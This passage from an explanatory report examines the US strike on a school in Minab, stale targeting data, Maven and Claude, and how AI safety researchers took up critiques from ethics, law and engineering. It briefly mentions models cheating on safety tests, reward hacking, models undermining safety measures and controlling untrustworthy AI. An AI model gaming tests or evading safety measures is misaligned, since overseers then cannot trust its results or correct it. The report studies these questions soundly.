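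The UN mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this "went beyond mere negligence". It named a war crime, launching an indiscriminate attack. The missile hit the building its operators had chosen, but an attack can still be indiscriminate in law if it is insufficiently directed at a military objective, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", which could suggest that the planners knew it was a school. They meant to hit the building, but no public evidence shows that they knew this.

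The mission therefore based its finding on recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk, rather than negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. It had to infer what American officers knew because Washington did not reply to its three letters. The Bloomberg account could support either conclusion. Commanders look reckless if they knew that parts of the database were years out of date and ordered 1,000 strikes from it with almost nobody left to check for civilians. An officer who sincerely believed that Maven would flag old entries looks negligent, because that officer did not know about the risk.

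The analyst's remarks from 2019 show that the US government had information about the changes, which makes its failure to verify harder to excuse. But they don't prove that any officer who planned or approved the strike had that information. The mission's conclusion is about the United States as a state, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the one a criminal court would need to convict an officer.

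### Remedies and what has changed

The only specific change reported so far is a set of software features that Palantir added after the strike. They "re-review underlying intelligence" to find factors that would disqualify a target and inconsistencies that people may have missed, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies already. Central Command plans its strikes in Maven, so the practical response to its overreliance on AI has been to use AI to check targets as well as rank them.

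There is a good statistical case for setting a low threshold for flagging targets. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are civilian buildings with stale labels, and that the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. Only about 15 percent of its roughly 59 flags would be correct. But checking a false flag might take an analyst an hour, while missing a stale label can lead to the destruction of a school.

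The software would still miss the tenth building. Officers who treat the absence of a flag as clearance would repeat the mistake that Bloomberg's sources describe, this time with a system that is easier to trust because it does raise alarms. The software also needs sources outside the DIA's database, such as new images and public maps, because checking an entry against itself won't reveal an error.

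More staff and slower approval would address the reviews that failed or never happened. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours. Fifty analysts could do that in one ten-hour day, while the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would need 50 such days. The command could have spread the work over the months before the war, since most of its fixed targets had been on the list for years. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has rebuilt its civilian-harm teams.

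Human Rights Watch's *Iran* called in March for both reform and accountability, and the UN mission wants compensation for the victims and independent investigations of those responsible. No prosecution is publicly known, and the precedents are discouraging. After the 2015 strike in Afghanistan, the military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, and after the 2021 strike it disciplined nobody. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. It would also be hard to decide fairly whom to prosecute, because the analysts who failed to update the entry, the officials who cut the staff and the officer who approved the strike each knew only some of the facts.

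Limits on systems like Maven have made the least progress. More than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a March letter what part Maven and other AI tools had played. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, and it has made Maven central to its operations. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Maven, since people still approve the strikes. Narrower limits are possible, such as a cap on how many targets one reviewer may approve in an hour.

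### Whether "alignment" and "hallucination" were the wrong words

Much of the press coverage after the strike was about whether Claude had chosen the school, a question Baker considers a distraction. Baker borrows from the STS scholar Morgan Ames, who calls a technology "charismatic" when it draws attention to itself and away from everything around it. Baker argues that language models had become so charismatic that people discussed hallucination and alignment when they should have asked who had sped up targeting and why. In Baker's view, talk of an "AI error" made the strike sound like something better guardrails could have prevented, and gave the people who made those decisions "a place to hide".

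Baker is right about hallucination on the present evidence, because the DIA's label predates all the language models in question. The word fits the chatbot's report about the Chinese ship much better.

"Alignment" also fits poorly, because nobody has reported that Maven or Claude pursued a goal its designers had not intended. Technical AI safety also studies badly chosen objectives, and a researcher could fairly criticize the Scarlet Dragon exercises on those grounds. They measured how fast the army could get from detection to decision, which risks the problem Goodhart's law describes. But officers had set that objective for themselves, and no change to Claude's training would have altered it.

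Baker is too confident that the language model "was never what mattered". The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the Times. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web (2026). The language model would be part of the explanation if the logs showed that an officer had read Claude's summary of the Minab file and that the summary had left out the age of the entry.

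The technical vocabulary also includes more than the two words Baker criticises. The term "automation bias" describes what Bloomberg's sources said about Maven's users, and database engineers have long dealt with stale records. Those engineers would probably also disagree with Baker about guardrails. A rule blocking any target that nobody had checked for five years could have worked without AI, since it needed only a date beside each entry and an officer with the authority to hold up the strike.

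## Which critiques technical researchers adopted, ignored or answered

Baker's complaint about the word "alignment" is one of many critiques of technical AI safety. A critique counts as adopted if it changed what technical researchers do or study, and if they credit the critics or left some other trace of the influence. It counts as answered if someone argued against it, and as ignored if documents that ought to discuss it don't.

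Researchers can also adopt a critique's words without its remedy, as when a company calls its tests "sociotechnical" but still examines only a model's outputs. And critics don't always cause the changes they wanted, because engineers may have wanted them already.

### Two studies of a neighbouring divide

Two studies have measured how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who mostly study fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI.

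Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

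Of the collaborations in the study, 83.1 percent stayed within one field. The share was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. (The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but against each field separately.) If people had picked co-authors regardless of field, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one, so the separation is real. It may be narrower than it looks, though, because 51 percent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. The three percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one field or the other, so the study seems to have left these people out of the count or assigned them to a side.

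The claim that a few papers hold the two fields together is weaker. According to Roytburg and Miller's abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the bridging connections. But their results table covers authors, not papers, and shows that the best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, because a few prolific people connect most research networks, whatever the divide. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics authors were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels, which is better evidence of a gap.

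In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to read 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety (3,550 in the first version of the study). About half come from the two main AI ethics conferences. The rest are peer-reviewed safety papers and work by 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. The model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

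| Type of paper | Ethics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Neither engages with the other field nor combines the two | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Combines their concerns without engaging with the other side's positions | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Engages and combines ("critical bridging") | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Engages mainly to reject ("radical confrontation") | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the first group disengaged and define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores can't show intent. Someone writing about noisy sensors may have had no reason to discuss ethics. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, they agreed only moderately with the model at first. They agreed more after reading the model's reasons, which may have persuaded them.

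Sixty percent of safety papers never mention ethics research, and 75 percent of ethics papers never mention safety research. Researchers may also adopt concerns from the other field more readily than remedies. In the three small groups, between 42 and 50 percent of papers discussed discrimination and similar harms, compared with 35 percent of disengaged papers. But only 18 to 25 percent dealt with methods for measuring or reducing unfairness, compared with 30 percent of disengaged papers. Each of these differences between the small groups and the disengaged papers could be due to chance.

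Neither study directly measures contact with critical security studies or humanitarian law. Their samples omit the books and social science journals where Amoore and Suchman mostly publish, and the law reviews where lawyers publish. A safety researcher who wrote a paper with an expert on unfair loan decisions would count as a bridge, even if neither author knew of Article 57.

### Military use in the safety literature

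The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations. Its chapters on risk cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy, but none is about military use. The 2026 edition also dropped bias and privacy, which the previous one had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves the broader concerns to other bodies, such as a UN scientific panel.

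The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), left out military systems such as autonomous weapons. It explained that it excluded "narrow" AI, which performs one specific task, and that other forums covered these topics. This leaves a gap, because Lavender was a narrow system that the UN's draft rules on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover either. The distinction between narrow and general AI has also become less useful, because the US military now uses language models alongside Maven's older software.

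The field's best-known research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), presented safety as the prevention of accidents in machine learning. Its five problems include reward hacking and distribution shift, which explain much about the drone story and the farmer's pickup. None of the five concerns who chose the objective or whether anyone should pursue it. Raji and Dobbe compared this vocabulary with failures of real systems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They found that it described a range of those failures but needed a wider framing that included people and organisations.

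Critical and legal scholarship reaches some people who write about AI safety. The reading list of *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for the public sector, includes Amoore's *Doubtful Algorithms* and an article from *Security Dialogue*, a leading journal of critical security studies. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites the Red Cross's law blog and the journal *International Law Studies*. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) refers to the UN weapons talks and a House of Lords inquiry. These references show that the writers knew of the sources, but not that the sources changed anything.

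*The LLM Mirage* (2026) is a clearer case of adoption, this time from lawyers, because it acknowledges its source and bases its proposed rule on it. It objects that domestic laws and export controls often define weapons by how they work, for example by defining a firearm as a weapon that uses an explosive to expel a projectile. It proposes regulating AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects instead, with Article 36 weapons reviews as the model, but so far this is only a proposal.

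### Documentation and results by group

The critique that spread furthest came from inside computer science. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, and colleagues pointed out that datasets, unlike electronic components, usually come without a datasheet. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, they proposed a document for each dataset that covers why and how people collected it, what it contains, who labelled it, what it is unsuitable for and who maintains it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, a similar document for trained models.

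Such a sheet would have exposed weaknesses in some of the systems in this reference. SKYNET's sheet would have had to include the source of the analysts' examples of couriers, and one for the Defense Intelligence Agency's database would have shown how old its entries were. But recording this information would not have ensured that anyone acted on it.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each proposal and notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has adopted model cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) lists recent cards from Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. *MÖVE* (2026) describes how Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act makes documentation a legal duty for providers of general-purpose models. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

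*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research which found that model cards mostly describe the model, its training data and its intended use. They contain much less about the model's limitations and how the developer tested it, which a weapons reviewer would look at first.

Companies have adopted transparency reporting more than the openness it is meant to produce. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives 40. Part of the fall comes from the researchers raising the standard for several indicators. But the share of companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves also fell, from 74 to 30 percent, and training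 data remained one of the areas about which companies disclosed least.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted model cards to give results separately for different groups of people. This critique changed practice most in facial recognition, where vendors improved their products after outside audits and British police now commission tests by ethnicity and sex. It seems to have had less effect on research into frontier risks, since the international report no longer covers bias.

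Gebru, Mitchell and Joy Buolamwini probably succeeded partly because they are computer scientists and gave other engineers a form to fill in or an error rate to reduce. A critic who asks whether a category should exist gives engineers nothing comparable to work on.

### What "sociotechnical" came to mean

Critics often say that AI systems are sociotechnical, meaning that people, organisations and machines together produce the results. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a scheme for evaluating AI at three levels. For a targeting system, the first level would cover the classifier's error rates. The second would cover what officers do with its scores when they have 20 seconds per target. The third would cover effects on society, such as sources who stop phoning a journalist because they fear surveillance. Most of the legally relevant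 evidence about Lavender is at the second level, which a test of the software alone would miss.

This was a real change in research questions, but social critics were not its only source. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Weidinger and colleagues as saying that system safety, a branch of engineering, inspired their approach.

It is also unclear how many others followed. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) searched 37,260 abstracts in language processing and found 281 papers on what they call sociotechnical alignment, or making AI behave in socially desirable ways. They labelled the behaviour each paper aimed for, most often as "underspecified". The papers often didn't say whose values they meant and rarely used a theory to justify their choices. This is only limited evidence that researchers adopted the word "sociotechnical" without the remedy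 critics proposed, because annotators decided which papers had a sociotechnical focus, and a paper could qualify without using the word.

### Hazard analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues, gives the sociotechnical idea a definite procedure. The analyst starts from the losses that people want to avoid and works backwards to the conditions that could cause them, the rules that would prevent those conditions, and the ways in which the people or machines enforcing the rules could fail. An analysis of the Minab strike might run as follows:

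| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | Civilians die in a strike |
| Hazard | The target list includes a building whose present use nobody has checked |
| Constraint | No strike on an old entry without new evidence |
| Controls | A date beside each entry, and an officer who can stop the strike |
| How the controls could fail | The screen hides the date, the officer's post is vacant, or an analyst's warning goes into a separate system |

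The loss can occur even if every part of the software works, so Maven's image recognition could have performed perfectly in a test. The method can also include critics' concerns. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) counts discriminatory service and political polarisation as losses, alongside bodily harm.

AI companies have been slow to use structured hazard analysis. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading companies had all published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. Mylius tried STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) on an existing plan for controlling an untrustworthy AI system and concluded that it could find causes of failure that less structured methods may miss.

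In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) criticised the first edition of the international safety report for concentrating on technical fixes. He noted that the report recognised the need for system safety but left it out of the summary that most policymakers would read. The second edition names Dobbe and Mylius among its reviewers. One of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had written a paper with Dobbe on hazard analysis for AI, and the glossary defines STPA. None of this proves that Dobbe's criticism changed the text, but it does show that the report's organisers included critics in the process.

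Other engineers think AI companies have adopted their terms without keeping the meanings. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the example of "safety case", which in the nuclear industry means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework treated safety cases as a source of targets, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target set beforehand. AI companies also use "red-teaming" mostly for attempts to provoke harmful outputs, whereas in computer security it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds.

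The complaint about definitions may have had some success, since the international report now agrees with it. The report's 2026 glossary defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given operational context", which is close to the traditional meaning. Khlaaf and Myers West made the larger demand that democratic institutions, not developers, decide how much risk is tolerable. But Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025 and that most such efforts were still voluntary.

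### Questions about purpose

Technical researchers have mostly ignored whether a category or a system should exist at all. Their methods encourage this. A benchmark can rank two classifiers that look for "weapons transport", but no score can show that armies should stop sorting farmers' vehicles this way.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls this habit a "solutionist framing", the assumption that better technology can solve a problem that needs constant management and repair. (AUC is a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups.) It draws on past disasters to recommend senior safety posts, serious self-examination after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for flaws. The Pentagon did close to the opposite when it cut its civilian-harm teams before the Minab strike. These proposals would make an organisation safer at what it already does, but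 an army could adopt all of them and still keep a category that critics think it should abandon.

Technical researchers sometimes ask whether to build something at all. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, argued against lethal autonomous targeting in 2010, and many safety researchers supported a call in 2023 to pause the training of the most powerful models. Their reasons usually concern what a system might do, while critics more often object to its owners' purposes.

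Some of the critics' questions have a technical version. If nobody can independently establish who is a courier, nobody can measure a courier detector's error rate, and an engineer could refuse to build one for that reason alone. An analyst using STPA could also reach that conclusion, since there may be no control that prevents a loss. Much depends on whose losses the analyst lists. A contractor would probably think of the soldiers who use a targeting system before the families who live under its drones.

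### Replies to the critics

Some technical researchers say that critics underestimate what AI can do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that such critics have been called "AI capability deniers", and they also cite ethics research arguing that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West also treated worries about models undermining safety measures as speculative. AISI's cheating tests and the attack by OpenAI's agents have since shown that these critics were wrong to treat the risk as hypothetical. Their demand that companies put a number on the tolerable risk still stands, and the new evidence makes it more urgent.

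Greater capability doesn't answer every critique. It weakens the complaint that facial recognition makes mistakes, but not Bridges's objection to being scanned at all.

A related reply is that critics mistake fixable faults for permanent features of the technology. The fall in facial recognition errors supports this reply, and a weakness in Dobbe's claim that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron partly supports it too. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to a whole system in a particular setting, so nobody can build it into a model alone. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar point about aircraft, which regulators approve design by design and not as "vehicles" in general. This is correct, but testing a model alone is still useful, just as a steelmaker can test a beam without knowing which bridge it will hold up. In almost any system, a model that cheats in 1 percent of runs is a better component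 than one that cheats in half of them. Such a test misleads only when someone treats a good result as proof that the whole system is safe.

Engineers probably object most strongly that critics offer nothing they can test or build. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument", meaning that a call for justice or inclusivity may be right but still give no guidance on how to train a model. The complaint is fair for some critical writing, such as attempts to spread responsibility for a strike across everyone who uses commercial software, but less fair when critics make factual claims. If a scholar says that pressure to produce targets makes analysts see more militants, an army could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same files, setting a quota for one group and comparing the results.

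Other critiques concern values, and no experiment will settle them. Engineers make value judgements whenever they set a threshold, so rejecting a critique only because it can't be tested would rule out those judgements too.

*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (Häggström, 2026) is more conciliatory. It argues that the conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings and that they should unite against those who want to speed up AI. This argument may help resolve the dispute over attention and money, in which ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of distracting people from present harms. It would do less to answer a critic of military AI, who may fully understand Anthropic's position and still object to its support for the war effort.

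### What critics and lawyers took from technical work

Critical scholars have borrowed from computer science more openly than computer scientists have borrowed from them. Amoore's argument about doubt depends on the engineers' concept of ground truth, and Aradau and Blanke's argument about facial recognition depends on how training reduces error. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), which Suchman wrote with David Gray Widder and Sireesh Gururaja, is about technical research itself. It argues that military funding enlists AI researchers in preparing for war, even when the money is officially for basic research.

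Critical scholars borrow selectively from technical research. Specification gaming has had little influence on critical work about targeting, although it would help critics explain failures that served nobody's interests. Human-factors experiments, in which some groups resisted bad advice much better than others, would also complicate the claim that human oversight is an illusion. Critics sometimes lose technical details as well, as in Aradau and Blanke's account of how facial recognition learns.

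AI ethics research has similar gaps. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as critical bridging dealt with robustness against attacks, compared with 20 percent of the disengaged papers. Public oversight, which includes independent audits and incident reports, came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only 1 of the 21 from ethics. The low count in ethics is surprising, given how much ethics researchers have written about accountability.

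Critics who appeal to humanitarian law can also expect too much of it. Khlaaf and Myers West want fixed limits on risk for military AI that remain in line with that law, but the law sets no general error rate, so engineers would have to get the number from another source. A fixed limit can be compatible with the law if it applies to equipment before an army buys it and the commander still judges each attack separately.

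Lawyers have begun to read technical reports. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which covers civilians who use AI in wartime cyber operations, cites publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. Under the Red Cross's test, civilians normally lose their protection from attack only if their act causes the harm in a single causal step. A civilian who types one instruction to an AI agent may set off hundreds of steps, some of which nobody foresaw. Whether that civilian becomes a lawful target could depend on how much the agent decided for itself. Lawyers would need the agent's logs to determine how much it did.
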